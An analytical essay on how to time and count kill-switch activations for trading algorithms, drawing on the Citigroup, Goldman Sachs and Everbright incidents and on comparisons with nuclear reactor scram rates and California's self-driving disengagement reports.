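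On 2 May 2022, a UK bank holiday, a trader in the UK wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to hedge a client's trade. The trader entered 58 million as the number of index units instead of as the dollar value. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the basket came to $444 billion. A data feed had failed, so the system used a price of minus 1 and showed the basket's value as minus 58,000,000. The trader looked only at that figure, took it for the intended size and continued. Although the mistake was human, an algorithm carried it out, so the case shows how long people can take to stop one.

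At 08:56, two minutes after the trader entered the basket, a pop-up window listed 711 warnings. According to the PRA, 65 came from hard blocks and the rest from soft blocks. The window showed 18 lines at a time, and the trader could either cancel everything or override the soft warnings. The trader overrode them without scrolling down. One soft block had fired because the whole basket exceeded $100 million, but its message was at the bottom of the list and, without the data feed, did not give the basket's value. The trader then clicked "OK" on a second window, which showed that the remaining orders were worth about $196 billion.

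Traders may have learned to ignore these windows. In November 2020 a trader on the same desk closed a similar pop-up that turned out to indicate a real fault. The trader explained that traders often received it because of problems with market data and price limits. That year, Citigroup's own reviewers found that managers in part of its share-trading business did not monitor how traders overrode soft blocks. If people dismiss a warning every day, its time stamp shows when the system raised it but is weak evidence of when anyone could be expected to understand the danger.

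The hard blocks stopped 58 orders worth $248 billion. They applied to each stock separately, at $2 billion or 200 million shares, so 291 smaller orders passed. Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on the total value of a basket since 2013. A block with that desk's $4 billion limit would have stopped the whole basket, but London had no such block until 13 May 2022, eleven days after the error.

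Citigroup's execution system rejected another seven orders because of missing data and closed markets. At 08:56:40 its algorithm started selling the remaining 284, worth $189 billion. The algorithm spreads its sales over the day, which limited the damage. While it was selling, automatic controls suspended 242 of the orders. The other 42 were still live when the trader cancelled everything at 09:10:30. By then the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and a broad index of European shares had at one point fallen by just over 4%. Citigroup lost $48 million.

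Other staff had the information to stop the algorithm earlier. Within six seconds of the algorithm starting, a monitoring screen displayed 284 alerts, one for each order above $25 million. The team that normally watched that screen was on leave and had handed the job to a desk that usually monitored clients' orders. That desk did not escalate the alerts, and as the market fell, it answered clients' questions and searched the newswires for a cause. A separate monitoring team used a system that filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. The team e-mailed the desk about the incident at 09:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled, got no reply, and followed up four hours later.

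The trader noticed the problem at 09:07, while checking whether a junior colleague had booked the client's trade correctly. The risk system showed a large and growing short position where the trader expected a long one.

The override latency, measured from the start of the algorithm, was 13 minutes 50 seconds. The trader took about 10 minutes 20 seconds to notice. The remaining three and a half minutes covered the decision, the command and the cancellation, which succeeded only after "several attempts". The algorithm sold an average of about $100 million of shares a minute, so those three and a half minutes may have added some $350 million of sales. The detection interval is negative because the first warning came slightly before the algorithm started, but the five intervals still add up to the correct total.

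Timing each cancellation attempt would require good internal logs, which even a large bank may lack. In June 2018 Citigroup's internal auditors warned that weaknesses in its electronic trading could prevent it from effectively monitoring kill-switch activations and restarts. Citigroup planned to fix the problems by February 2019.

The PRA also describes a failure at Citigroup in May 2021. At 14:27 an exchange noticed that the firm was sending about 600 orders a second in one share. Citigroup's IT support staff asked a trading desk for approval and then cancelled the parent order, which stopped the orders by 14:45. By then the system had generated 1,066,493 child orders. The PRA does not say when the orders began, but at 600 a second that many would take just under 30 minutes, which puts the start at about 14:15. If so, the fault ran for roughly 12 minutes before the exchange noticed and up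 to 18 minutes more before Citigroup stopped it.

None of Citigroup's risk teams received an alert. In January 2021 the firm had switched off some duplicate checks in its order router, and a bug had also disabled the control against repeated orders months before the firm needed it.

### When people lift an automatic stop

On 20 August 2013, Goldman Sachs staff switched off a working automatic stop. The bank had installed new software to match its own options orders with clients' orders. According to the SEC (2015), a configuration error turned orders that should have waited for a matching client into live orders, all priced at $1. Goldman sent about 16,000 of them to exchanges in less than an hour, before regular trading opened.

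Goldman's systems included circuit breakers that shut off outgoing options orders when the message rate became too high. When they tripped, an employee lifted several of them. The Star's *Goldman settles SEC charges over 2013 trading incident* (2015) reports that he worked in "Mission Control", the unit that monitored the bank's trading systems, that he believed he had the authority to lift them, and that no one objected. He kept lifting them through the pre-market period and for two minutes after the open, according to SEC Actions' *SEC Sanctions Goldman Based on Market Access Rule*. The SEC found that Goldman had not properly circulated its policies on the circuit breakers and that the employees responsible did not fully understand them.

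Releases like these affect how to measure latency. Suppose a block fires three seconds after a fault begins, someone lifts it a minute later, and the algorithm runs for another 40 minutes before a person stops it for good. A log that recorded only the first stop would show a latency of three seconds. Latency has to be measured from the start of the fault to the final stop, and the log should show every release in between.

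Goldman stopped creating the orders before the market opened and began cancelling those it had sent, but it did not finish in time. About 1.5 million contracts traded within minutes of the open. In this case, total latency mattered less than meeting a fixed deadline, since a firm that took 50 minutes but finished a minute before the open would have avoided those trades.

A firm's loss is a poor measure of how quickly it reacted, because the loss also depends on the exchanges' rules on mistaken trades. Goldman faced a possible loss of $500 million but lost about $38 million, as SEC Actions explains, because exchanges cancelled or repriced many of the trades. Knight, which took about 45 minutes to stop its router in 2012, got almost no such relief.

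Deciding when to resume is difficult even for firms whose algorithms work properly. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share and futures prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes. SEC and CFTC staff investigated together, and the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* dates their main findings to 30 September 2010.

Two kinds of automatic pause occurred that afternoon. At 2:45:28 p.m., as the main stock-index future hit its low for the day, CME's systems paused trading in it for five seconds. The pause ended automatically. According to IFM (2011), traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but no trades could occur.

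In individual shares, many market makers' systems stopped when prices moved beyond set thresholds, as the firms had designed them to do, according to The Economist's *What caused the flash crash* (2010). People at those firms then had to assess the situation and decide whether to go on trading, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. With so many buyers and sellers gone, some shares traded at a penny and others at $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, made at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier.

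An activation record should therefore include a seventh time, t₆, when trading resumes. The length of the stoppage, t₆ − t₅, is separate from override latency, and a short stoppage is not necessarily good. Goldman's staff resumed trading too soon, but in 2010 each firm that stayed out of the market made it harder for everyone else to trade at a sensible price.

### Everbright's two seconds

Everbright Securities, a Chinese broker, stopped its faulty program within about three minutes, but that was probably too late to make much difference. On 16 August 2013, one of its traders asked a programmer how to use a function for resending orders. The programmer pressed the button to demonstrate, according to the Peking University article *光大乌龙指*. The command should have topped up purchases of 24 shares, but the program ordered 24 baskets of shares, each worth about 1 billion yuan.

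Everbright published its own timeline two days later, and Zhang's *内部控制与风险管理缺陷及其防控对策*, a university case study of the firm's internal controls, reproduces it. The program generated 26,082 unintended orders in the two seconds after 11:05:08. At 11:07 the trader noticed abnormal totals and the Shanghai Stock Exchange phoned. The trader then quickly cancelled orders in batches and shut the program down.

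If the trader finished before 11:08, the override latency was between two and three minutes, several times shorter than Citigroup's and far shorter than Knight's. But the program had created every bad order before any person could have reacted, and the Shanghai index peaked at 11:05:56, at least a minute before the trader stepped in. There may also have been little left to cancel. The Shanghai Stock Exchange's *SSE Q&A on “Incident of Everbright Securities” on August 16* explains that all the orders were of a type that trades immediately at the five best prices and cancels whatever remains.

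Only an automatic limit could have prevented the purchases. Everbright had set a limit of 80 million yuan for the day, but its system failed to check the available funds for orders of this type. China's securities regulator put the orders at 23.4 billion yuan, almost 300 times the limit, in a statement carried by WatersTechnology's *CSRC Widens Everbright Glitch Probe*. Of these, 7.27 billion yuan traded. *Error costs Everbright millions* (Chen, 2013) reports the regulator's findings that the firm had used the system for fewer than 15 trading days, had not tested it enough, and had never brought the department that ran it under its internal risk controls.

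The exchange's monitoring system began raising alerts after 11:05, and its staff had identified Everbright's account by 11:06. When they phoned the firm at 11:07, the managers and compliance officer they reached were either out of the office or knew too little to explain what had happened. Everbright first offered an explanation at 12:00 and informed the public at 14:19. The trader had stopped the program nearly an hour before the firm could explain the fault. Knight's staff, by contrast, had looked for the cause while their router was still trading.

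Accounts differ on how Everbright stopped the erroneous trading. Caixin's *The Day Everbright Had to Pull Power Plugs to Stop Erroneous Trading* (2013) suggests that staff cut the power, whereas the firm's timeline describes a batch cancellation and does not mention plugs. If they did cut the power, a log of kill-switch commands would have missed it. Zhang also relays press reports that investigators found Everbright's programmers had changed the trading software four times between that evening and the next morning. Investigators usually have to get t₁ to t₄ from the firm's own records, which are weak evidence if the firm's programmers can edit them.

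After stopping the program, Everbright still owned billions of yuan of unwanted shares, so it sold index futures to protect itself against a fall in their price. The regulator treated the sales made that afternoon, before the public announcement, as insider trading. The resulting penalties were about 523 million yuan, more than the 194 million yuan the firm first gave as its possible loss, according to China Daily's *Trading mishap reveals flaws in securities sector* (2013).

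### The incidents compared

The table uses local times. The start of Citigroup's 2021 failure is the estimate derived above from its order count.

| Incident | Onset | First alert | Stop | Who or what stopped it | Loss | Stages without a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citigroup, 2 May 2022 | 08:56:40 | 08:56 | 09:10:30 | Automatic controls suspended 242 orders; the trader cancelled the rest | $48 million | Decision, command |
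| Citigroup, May 2021 | About 14:15 | 14:27, at the exchange | By 14:45 | IT staff, with a trading desk's approval | The PRA gives no figure | Staff noticing, decision, command |
| Goldman Sachs, 20 August 2013 | Before the open | Before the open | New orders ended before the open; some earlier ones traded after it | Automatic blocks, which staff lifted; then Goldman's staff | About $38 million | All; the SEC's announcement gives no clock times |
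| Everbright, 16 August 2013 | 11:05:08 | Soon after 11:05, at the exchange | 11:07 | The trader | 194 million yuan (first estimate) | Decision, command, last cancellation |

None of these accounts gives a time for the decision to stop. Only the account of the 2022 Citigroup case separates the delay before a person noticed the fault from the delay after, and about three quarters of the total came before. The May 2021 case is consistent with this, since an exchange noticed the fault before the firm did. Two cases are too few to establish a general rule, but they suggest that a better way of alerting someone would often save more time than a faster kill switch.

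The table also mixes a typing error, a repeating order, a configuration mistake and a defective resend function, which do damage at very different speeds. Three minutes was too long at Everbright, while a firm whose algorithm buys one unwanted share a minute could take an hour to stop it without much harm. Latencies are more informative alongside a measure of how fast the fault did damage, such as dollars traded per minute.

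### Why published times mislead

The median of these latencies would describe only failures bad enough for a regulator to write about. Suppose an industry makes 100 stops over several years. In 95 of them, a trader notices the problem within seconds and the whole process takes ten seconds. The other five take thirty minutes each and cause large losses. If regulators publish only those five, the public median is thirty minutes, which is 180 times the true median of ten seconds.

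If regulators published 50 disasters instead of five, the median stopping time in public cases would be more stable but just as biased, because uneventful stops would still be missing. To correct the bias, an analyst would need to know about those stops, or at least how many there were.

Surveillance figures from the Shanghai Stock Exchange give an idea of how much selection can occur. The exchange said in 2013 that its system raised over 100 alerts about abnormal trading on an average day, and that its staff passed on nearly 1,000 a year for further inquiry. That is roughly one alert in 24, assuming about 240 trading days a year. Most of these alerts probably had nothing to do with faulty algorithms, and very few led to a published timeline.

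Public records may also undercount runaway algorithms that buy far too much at ordinary prices. The exchange explained that markets usually announce price errors during the day, because an absurd price is easy to recognise. They seldom announce quantity errors, because a very large order at a normal price may be genuine.

Smaller incidents normally stay private, and outsiders might never have learned of Citigroup's without its much larger error in 2022. The PRA described the November 2020 and May 2021 failures in its penalty notice for that error. In another case, from May 2018, Citigroup's monitoring system listed alerts in sequence without ranking them by size, and staff saw an important one only after an auction had closed. The loss was $2.7 million.

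Published cases are still useful evidence about how delays arise, but they cannot show how often such delays happen.

### Faults that nobody notices

Any set of override records would make firms look quicker to stop faulty algorithms than they are, because it would omit the faults that nobody overrode. Suppose an algorithm rounds prices in the wrong direction and loses $200 a day for two years, until the firm replaces it for unrelated reasons. The fault has no override latency, so it does not appear in the data, even though never catching a fault is a worse failure of attention than catching it late.

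Medical researchers face the same problem when a study ends before every patient has recovered. For the patients who are still ill, they record that recovery took at least as long as the study lasted, which statisticians call a censored observation. A firm that discovers an old fault in an audit could likewise record a latency of at least two years. Faults that the firm never discovers would still be missing from its records.

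A fault may go unnoticed because its losses are small or because the algorithm trades too little. Most controls check for orders that are too large or too frequent. In Citigroup's incident of November 2020, a software change applied price limits to orders that should not have had them. The trader noticed the problem only because the orders were taking a long time to trade.

An average cannot be calculated when some cases are censored, because their values are unknown, but a median and a high percentile may still work. In the example of 100 stops, the median is ten seconds and the average is just under 100 seconds, which is not close to the time any stop took. The 99th percentile, the time within which the firms completed 99 of the 100 stops, is thirty minutes. The 95th percentile is still ten seconds, so it misses the slow cases.

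Both the median and the high percentile are necessary because they describe different risks. A firm that takes twenty seconds every time has a median twice as long as in the original example, but it never leaves a faulty algorithm running for thirty minutes, as happened there. The five slow stops in that example account for 90% of all the time that faulty algorithms were running. A regulator worried about large losses should care more about the high percentile.

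If six more faults went unnoticed, making 106 in total, the median would still be ten seconds. The 95th percentile would fall among the unnoticed faults, so we would know only that it is at least as long as the shortest time any of them had been running. Reporting this lower bound is uncomfortable, but it is more accurate than reporting ten seconds.

A firm with five stops a year has too few observations to estimate a 99th percentile, and would do better to report the number of stops, the median time and the slowest time. An industry body could pool data from several firms if they all measured the time between the same two events.

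### Times from annual tests

Drills could avoid some of these problems. A tester who inserts a fault knows exactly when it began, which is the time investigators find hardest to establish from order data. Every drill also produces a result, whether the response is quick, slow or absent. European firms could add timings to the annual stress tests they already run.

The cancellation interval depends mainly on machines, so the interval measured in a test should be reasonably close to that in a live event if the test uses a realistic number of open orders. A test environment may respond faster than a real venue on a busy day, so the firm should also measure how long venues take to confirm ordinary cancellations.

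Drills are more likely to understate attention and decision times. Staff who know that a drill is coming will be watching for it, and managers tend to schedule drills for days when the right people are present. Stopping a simulated algorithm has no consequences, whereas a trader who stops a real one may lose money, upset a client and have to explain the decision afterwards.

Citigroup's error happened in conditions that few drills would reproduce. It was a bank holiday, one monitoring team was on leave, a data feed and a pricing tool were unavailable, and clients were calling about the falling market. The PRA criticised Citigroup for testing its algorithms one system at a time instead of following orders from entry to the exchange. Several controls worked as designed that morning and might well have passed separate tests, but there were gaps where one system or team relied on another.

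A more realistic drill would be unannounced and held on a randomly chosen day, including holidays. The firm could send simulated orders and alerts to the screens staff use, mixed with the usual warnings, while keeping the orders away from the exchange. It would log the time of each stage and record a non-response if nobody reacted within a set time, perhaps thirty minutes. It could also test whether staff know who may lift a block, since Goldman's staff did not.

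Such drills carry risks. In October 2011, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million because test data produced live quotes. Staff might also stop a healthy algorithm during a drill or, after many drills, mistake a real alert for another exercise.

Staff may take longer to notice a simulated fault than a severe live one, because only the live fault moves prices and prompts calls from outside the firm. The Shanghai exchange, for example, phoned Everbright within two minutes. Drills can also make staff look faster, so firms should report drill times and live times separately for each stage. If staff typically notice simulated faults within 15 seconds but take several minutes to notice real ones, the difference is a rough measure of how much the drills overstate their speed.

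## How often controls fire and what the counts mean

A firm can count its kill switch activations even if it cannot time them, but it has to define what counts as one activation. For example, it could count each decision to stop trading once, however many switches carry it out. The activation rate is this count divided by a measure of exposure, and the choice of measure can change which of two firms has the higher rate.

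### Choosing what to divide by

This example compares two invented firms over a year of 250 trading days. Firm A is a market maker with 20 algorithms. It sent 2 billion orders, traded €50 billion and used its kill switch four times. Firm B is a broker that uses 5 algorithms to trade for large funds. It sent 20 million orders, traded €100 billion and used its kill switch twice.

| Exposure | Firm A | Firm B | Higher rate |
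|---|---|---|---|
| Firm-days | 16 per 1,000 | 8 per 1,000 | A, by a factor of 2 |
| Algorithms running | 0.2 each | 0.4 each | B, by a factor of 2 |
| Orders sent | 2 per billion | 100 per billion | B, by a factor of 50 |
| Value traded | 8 per €100 billion | 2 per €100 billion | A, by a factor of 4 |

Firm-days are easy to count and hard to manipulate, but they count a firm with one algorithm the same as a bank that runs hundreds. The number of orders is closer to the number of chances for something to go wrong. But market makers replace their orders all day, so their rates will look low, and any firm could reduce its rate by sending more messages. Value traded reflects the money at stake, but it moves with prices. If share prices rose by 20% and nothing else changed, the rate would fall by 17%.

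Counts per algorithm or per strategy are unreliable because of the inconsistency ESMA found in how firms define a strategy, even though an algorithm is usually what people want to stop. Firm A has four activations per strategy if it calls all its trading one strategy, but 0.002 if it claims 2,000 strategies. ESMA's briefing now defines a strategy as a set of decision logic that pursues a defined trading objective and results in observable trading behaviour, which should remove the most extreme claims. But ESMA also accepts that an objective may be specific to an instrument or a venue, so a firm that makes markets in 500 shares could still argue for one strategy or for 500.

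Some faults also lie outside any trading strategy. Knight's was in an order router that served many parts of the firm. *The Stack Inversion*, an article on the architecture of automated trading systems, argues that researchers focus too much on algorithms and too little on the interdependent layers of technology around them. The same criticism applies to a rate per algorithm.

Public figures for exposure are scarce. The FCA's *Information on algorithmic traders* (2026), a reply to a freedom-of-information request, reports that 1,575 people are registered with it as algorithmic traders. Over 250 trading days that makes about 394,000 trader-days, but one person may look after anywhere from one algorithm to fifty. The figure also does not show how many firms employ these people, how many worked on a given day, or how many orders their algorithms sent. The number of traders might be more useful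 for measuring workload. If orders doubled while the number of registered traders stayed the same, each person would have twice as much to watch.

Firm-days are probably the best main denominator, because a regulator can establish from venues' order records which firms traded on which days. Also reporting rates by number of orders and by value would show whether a difference between firms depends on the choice of denominator.

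### How much a few activations can show

Suppose 40 firms each trade for 250 days, a total of 10,000 firm-days, and report three activations between them. The rate is 0.3 per 1,000 firm-days. The following year, the same firms, with the same systems and staff, might easily report one activation or six.

Statisticians usually model counts of rare events with the Poisson distribution. If the expected number of events is λ, the probability of seeing exactly k of them is:

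P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k ÷ k!

A 95% interval covers the values of λ that are reasonably compatible with the count. The chance of three or more activations would be only 2.5% if λ were 0.62, and the chance of three or fewer would be 2.5% if λ were 8.77. Dividing both values by 10,000 firm-days gives an interval from about 0.06 to 0.88 activations per 1,000 firm-days, a 14-fold range.

A count of zero can also occur when the true rate is well above zero. If the expected number of events is λ, the probability of seeing none is e^(−λ), which falls to 5% when λ is about 3. Forty firms with no activations in a year could therefore, at 95% confidence, have a true rate of up to 0.3 per 1,000 firm-days, the same rate estimated above from three activations. The limit for a single firm with no activations in 250 days is much higher, at about three a year.

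Comparing groups of firms is harder still. If two groups of 40 firms had the same true activation rate and reported nine activations between them, chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as three and six about half the time. A split of 30 and 60 would be very unlikely to arise by chance, but at 0.3 activations per 1,000 firm-days, a group of 40 firms would need ten years to reach 30.

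These calculations assume that activations are independent. If all three happened on the same afternoon because prices were falling, they are closer to one event than to three, and the interval is too narrow.

### When traders stop their algorithms

No regulator or exchange appears to publish a regular count of kill-switch activations, blocked orders or triggers of an exchange's risk controls. The available numbers come from single incidents, such as the 58 orders that Citigroup's hard blocks stopped in May 2022. Interviews with traders cannot establish how often controls fire, but they show why people stop algorithms, and the reason is often not a fault in the algorithm.

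For *Structured interviews of computer-based traders* (2012), a study for the UK government, Beunza, Millo and Pardo-Guerra interviewed 14 senior market participants in late 2011. At one firm with almost fully automated systems, staff called the traders "anti-traders" because their job was to wind down positions if the market behaved strangely or a system failed. Another interviewee said that a price move of 2% or 3% on real news could lower a model's confidence in its forecasts enough to make it sell its holdings. Delayed market data was also a reason to shut down, since the model would be trading on unreliable information.

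Min and Borch (2022) found similar reasons in a larger study, *Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading*, which drew on 189 interviews at 141 institutions between 2017 and 2020. They describe pressing the kill switch as routine for a firm facing excessive losses. If they are right, activations may be more common than FIA's description of the switch as a last resort suggests, but they give no count.

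They also describe one activation in detail. Tyler Capital, a London firm with about 50 staff, trades futures in Chicago using machine-learning models. In February 2017 a ship dragging its anchor cut both undersea cables carrying the firm's high-speed link to the United States. The trading system, housed next to the exchange, kept working normally, but staff in London could no longer monitor its orders closely. The head of trading set up a manual monitoring tool from the exchange, judged it slightly too slow, and used the kill switch nearly 30 minutes after the first alert. The link returned about twelve hours later, and staff checked the system and all its orders.

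A count would not distinguish this stop from one for a runaway algorithm, although this algorithm had not malfunctioned. The case also shows why the speed of a stop has to be considered together with the reason for it. Min and Borch note that half an hour is slow for automated trading, but they think most firms would have reacted much faster to a critical failure.

Tyler Capital may not be typical. It let the researchers use its name, and they believe it had gone further than most firms in adopting the practices of unusually reliable organisations. They checked the accounts they were given against internal documents and their own observations, but acknowledge that trading firms have an interest in appearing careful.

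Borch and Lange (2017), in *High-frequency Trader Subjectivity*, found that high-frequency traders use techniques of self-discipline to keep their emotions from interfering with their algorithms. This is sensible if the usual mistake is to panic and switch off a profitable strategy after a bad hour, but it could also delay a stop that is needed. A firm with few activations might have unusually disciplined traders, and it would be hard to tell from the count whether their discipline had helped.

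Stops can also come in clusters. During the flash crash of 2010, NYSE's public data feed fell more than 20 seconds behind, on average, for several stocks. Many firms' systems compared this feed with the exchange's faster private one and automatically withdrew from the market when the two disagreed. SEC and CFTC staff concluded that these withdrawals did not play a dominant role in the crash, but other researchers have disputed this. Min and Borch use the case to argue that precautions that make sense for each firm can make a crash worse if many firms take them together. A count for that day would include many activations with the same cause, so it would not measure how many algorithms were faulty or how many interventions succeeded.

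### Four explanations for a low count

Suppose a firm reports one activation in five years. Its algorithms may be very good, or its earlier controls may block mistakes before anyone needs the kill switch. Staff may also fail to notice when an algorithm goes wrong, or notice but be reluctant to act. A regulator would want to praise the firm in the first two cases and intervene in the other two.

Other records can help to separate these explanations.

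| Explanation | What the firm's other records should show |
|---|---|
| Sound algorithms | Few blocked orders, and few faults discovered afterwards |
| Tight earlier controls | Many blocked orders that turn out to be mistakes |
| Poor detection | Faults that audits, clients or exchanges discovered first |
| Reluctance to stop | Alerts that staff read long before they acted |

Faults found afterwards are the most important addition. With them, a firm can calculate the share of its known faults that somebody stopped:

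catch share = faults that someone stopped ÷ (faults that someone stopped + faults found afterwards)

If two firms each stopped two faulty algorithms last year, their activation counts are equal. But if the first firm found no other faults when it reviewed its trading, and the second found eight, their catch shares (the percentage of known faults that each firm's controls stopped) are 100% and 20%.

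On this measure, a firm with thorough audits will look worse than a firm that never checks, because it will find more old faults. To examine every firm equally thoroughly, an outside auditor could pick 20 trading days at random for each one, compare what its algorithms did with what they should have done, and count the faults that nobody had stopped. That would be expensive, so a regulator might do it only every few years.

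The record should include false alarms too. A moderate number is a good sign, because staff who wait until they are certain of a fault will stop some algorithms too late. If all ten of a firm's activations revealed serious faults, staff probably let some doubtful cases run. But traders might start to ignore alerts if only one activation in ten revealed a fault.

Releases of blocked orders need the same treatment. Suppose a firm's hard blocks stopped 400 orders and staff released 380 of them. If the released orders were genuine, the limits are too tight and the firm is teaching its staff to approve releases without much thought. If 50 were mistakes, the people who approve releases are not doing their job. The firm can tell these cases apart only if somebody records how each order turned out. ESMA expects firms to have written procedures for what happens after a control fires, including when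 blocks trigger repeatedly, and recording the outcome would be a small extra step.

### Unplanned reactor shutdowns

The nuclear industry has long experience with a published rate of emergency stops. A scram is the rapid shutdown of a nuclear reactor, which an automatic protection system or a human operator can start. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tracks unplanned scrams against the hours in which a reactor is critical, meaning that it is sustaining a nuclear chain reaction:

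scram rate = unplanned scrams in the last four quarters ÷ critical hours in the last four quarters × 7,000

The NRC's *RIS 00-021* (2000) explains that 7,000 hours is about a year of operation for a reactor that runs 80% of the time, so a rate of 1 means roughly one scram a year. All power companies report their figures every quarter, although reporting is voluntary. The NRC checks the figures through inspections and publishes a colour-coded result for each plant.

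The NRC displays no rate for a reactor with fewer than 2,400 critical hours in the four quarters, because a rate can mislead when the exposure is small. One scram in 2,000 hours would give a rate of 3.5. Taiwan's regulator uses the same measure, and its first threshold for concern is 3, according to the Nuclear Safety Commission's *The Thresholds of Performance Indicator*. A single scram could therefore make a good plant look like a poor one. A trading regulator could likewise publish no rate for any group below, say, 10,000 firm-days.

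Nuclear regulators differ on whether to count shutdowns that people trigger. The American rate includes both manual and automatic scrams, while the Canadian rate includes only automatic ones, according to the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission's data sheet *Reactor Trip Rate (RTR)*. If a reactor had two automatic scrams and one manual scram in 7,000 critical hours, its rate would be 3 in the United States and 2 in Canada.

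Some in the American nuclear industry feared that counting manual scrams might make an operator who saw a problem developing hesitate to shut down the reactor, because the shutdown would count against the plant. In response, the NRC began a six-month trial of a replacement indicator in October 2000. To avoid singling out manual scrams, it covered any unplanned shutdown in response to abnormal conditions that took the reactor out of operation within 15 minutes, whatever method the operators used.

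The NRC kept the existing indicator after testing the replacement. According to its *Regulatory Issue Summary 2002-04 Results of the Pilot Test* (2002), the pilot plants reported the same eight events under both definitions. NRC staff then reviewed all 92 scrams that the industry had reported in 2000 and found 13 that the replacement would probably have missed. A simple clarification would have captured six of them, but the working group could not find a simple wording for the other seven. The NRC also concluded that the replacement did not resolve the original worry, since an operator who wanted to avoid a mark against the plant could still hesitate.

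A related indicator counted scrams in which a plant also lost its normal means of removing heat, but its unclear wording led plants to miss these events. Historical data suggested that the pilot plants should have about 2.4 of them in six months. The plants reported two under a revised definition and none under the old one, although the old one should have captured both. As far as the NRC's account shows, they were reporting in good faith. Kill-switch activations vary much more from firm to firm and would be at least as easy to miscount.

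The NRC's oversight process is now under review. In April, the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, proposed that the NRC drop the successor to the heat-removal indicator (Riti, 2026, *Reactor Oversight Process Whitepaper*). Half of the formal questions since 2022 about how to report indicators have concerned that successor. The association has an interest in less reporting, but it does not propose dropping the main scram rate. It argues that this rate already includes every unplanned scram and that inspectors follow up on each one.

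The scram rate is useful largely because of those inspections. Someone investigates each scram, so the NRC does not have to guess from the total whether a plant performed badly or was unlucky. A scram is also a much clearer event than most trading stops, because it shuts down a whole reactor, whereas a trader may cancel only one algorithm's orders in one share.

### Drivers who take over from self-driving cars

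California collected something closer to a count of overrides. From 2014 its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) required companies testing self-driving cars to report their "disengagements" each year. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) defines a disengagement as a deactivation of the autonomous mode because the technology failed or because safety required the test driver to take control. For cars without a driver, it meant a deactivation required for safety. Companies also reported the miles they had driven, so anyone could calculate the number of disengagements per mile.

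In an early report, Delphi, a car-parts company, counted 178 disengagements in 3,125 miles, or about one every 18 miles. The campaign group Consumer Watchdog used such figures in *Autonomous Vehicles Not Ready for Deployment Without Drivers to Grab the Wheel* to argue that the cars still needed human drivers. It also reported that 272 of Google's 341 disengagements involved a failure of the technology, while drivers initiated the other 69 for safety reasons. The total alone would reveal little about how often drivers had used their own judgement.

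The rate had other problems as a comparison between companies. A company that tested on empty motorways would have fewer disengagements than one that tested in central San Francisco. Telling drivers to take over at the slightest doubt, rather than to wait, would increase a company's disengagements, though its testing might well be safer. The definition also depended on what safety "required", which two careful drivers could judge differently. In February, the California DMV warned in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) that the reports "are not designed for comparative analysis across companies".

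The reports also left out cars in commercial service. They covered the more than 9 million test miles that permit holders drove in the year to November 2025, but companies did not have to report disengagements for driving under a deployment permit, which a company needs in order to charge passengers. As a company's cars improved and moved into commercial service, the reports left out more of its driving.

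California has now abandoned disengagement reports. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes rules that the department adopted on 28 April 2026. Companies must instead report system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking, along with crashes and total miles. Some of the new rules are taking effect in stages. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that disengagement reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights", because they included precautionary and routine interventions. Companies had lobbied for the change, partly to avoid reporting events that had nothing to do with safety.

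The new measures leave less to judgement. A hard-braking event, for example, counts only if the car slows by at least 3 metres per second, at a deceleration above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more. A report on an immobilised car must include how many minutes it stood in a traffic lane before a person drove it away, at the scene or remotely. The old reports did not require this figure, which directly measures how long people take to deal with a stuck machine.

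But California has also lost some information about human control, because companies must now report a test driver's takeover only if the driver was responding to a system failure. If a driver takes over to stop a car with no malfunction from making a bad decision, the company no longer has to report it. The table compares the reactor and car measures on this point.

| Measure | Exposure | Does a cautious human stop count? |
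|---|---|---|
| US scram rate | 7,000 critical hours | Yes, if unplanned |
| Canadian trip rate | 7,000 critical hours | No |
| California disengagements, until 2026 | Miles driven in testing | Yes, if safety required it |
| California system failures, from 2026 | Miles driven in testing and commercial service | Only after a system failure |

The Canadian rate and California's new one exclude most human judgement, so they measure the machine better. A count of kill-switch use built the same way would omit Tyler Capital's decision to stop a working system that it could no longer monitor properly. That decision was arguably a better example of human control than any of the public failures.

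### Whether to publish the counts

Consumer Watchdog defended the disengagement reports as the public's only way to learn what happened when companies tested on public roads. Trading firms use public markets in a similar way, and other investors can lose money when an algorithm runs out of control. Publishing activation counts would also help the firms, because a risk manager whose firm had two activations last year cannot tell whether that is high or low.

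The main objection to publishing activation counts is confidentiality, since a count published under a firm's name could embarrass it even if it had only taken a precaution. A regulator could meet most of this objection by publishing totals for large groups of firms, after a delay of some months. Very little would be lost, because a single firm has too few activations in a year to support a meaningful rate. Totals could still expose a firm if its group had only one activation all year and traders remembered which firm had stopped trading.

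Delaying publication would also reduce the risk to markets. Beunza and colleagues report that traders in a crisis already ask trusted contacts whether others are still trading. A live count of kill-switch use could encourage more firms to withdraw during the crisis, but an annual total would not.

The incentive to avoid a recorded stop is a harder problem. Suppose a trader notices an unexplained position. If using the kill switch adds to a count that the head of the desk must later explain, the trader may spend another five minutes looking for an innocent cause. The trader could also cancel the orders with an ordinary command, which stops the algorithm just as well but isn't counted.

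The strength of this incentive is uncertain. The NRC treated it as a real concern, but its account of the trial gives no example of an operator who delayed a scram to protect the plant's figures. Traders might be more easily tempted than reactor operators because they have more ways to stop a system without leaving a formal record and may personally lose money by stopping a profitable algorithm.

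Counting every fault, including those found afterwards, would weaken the temptation to delay a stop, because a delay would leave the number of faults unchanged and increase the recorded latency. Counting all stops, whatever the method, would also help, although the NRC's failed attempt to write such a definition suggests that it would take several tries. Regulators should also avoid setting a target for the number of stops, since a maximum would discourage necessary stops and a minimum would encourage firms to stage pointless ones.

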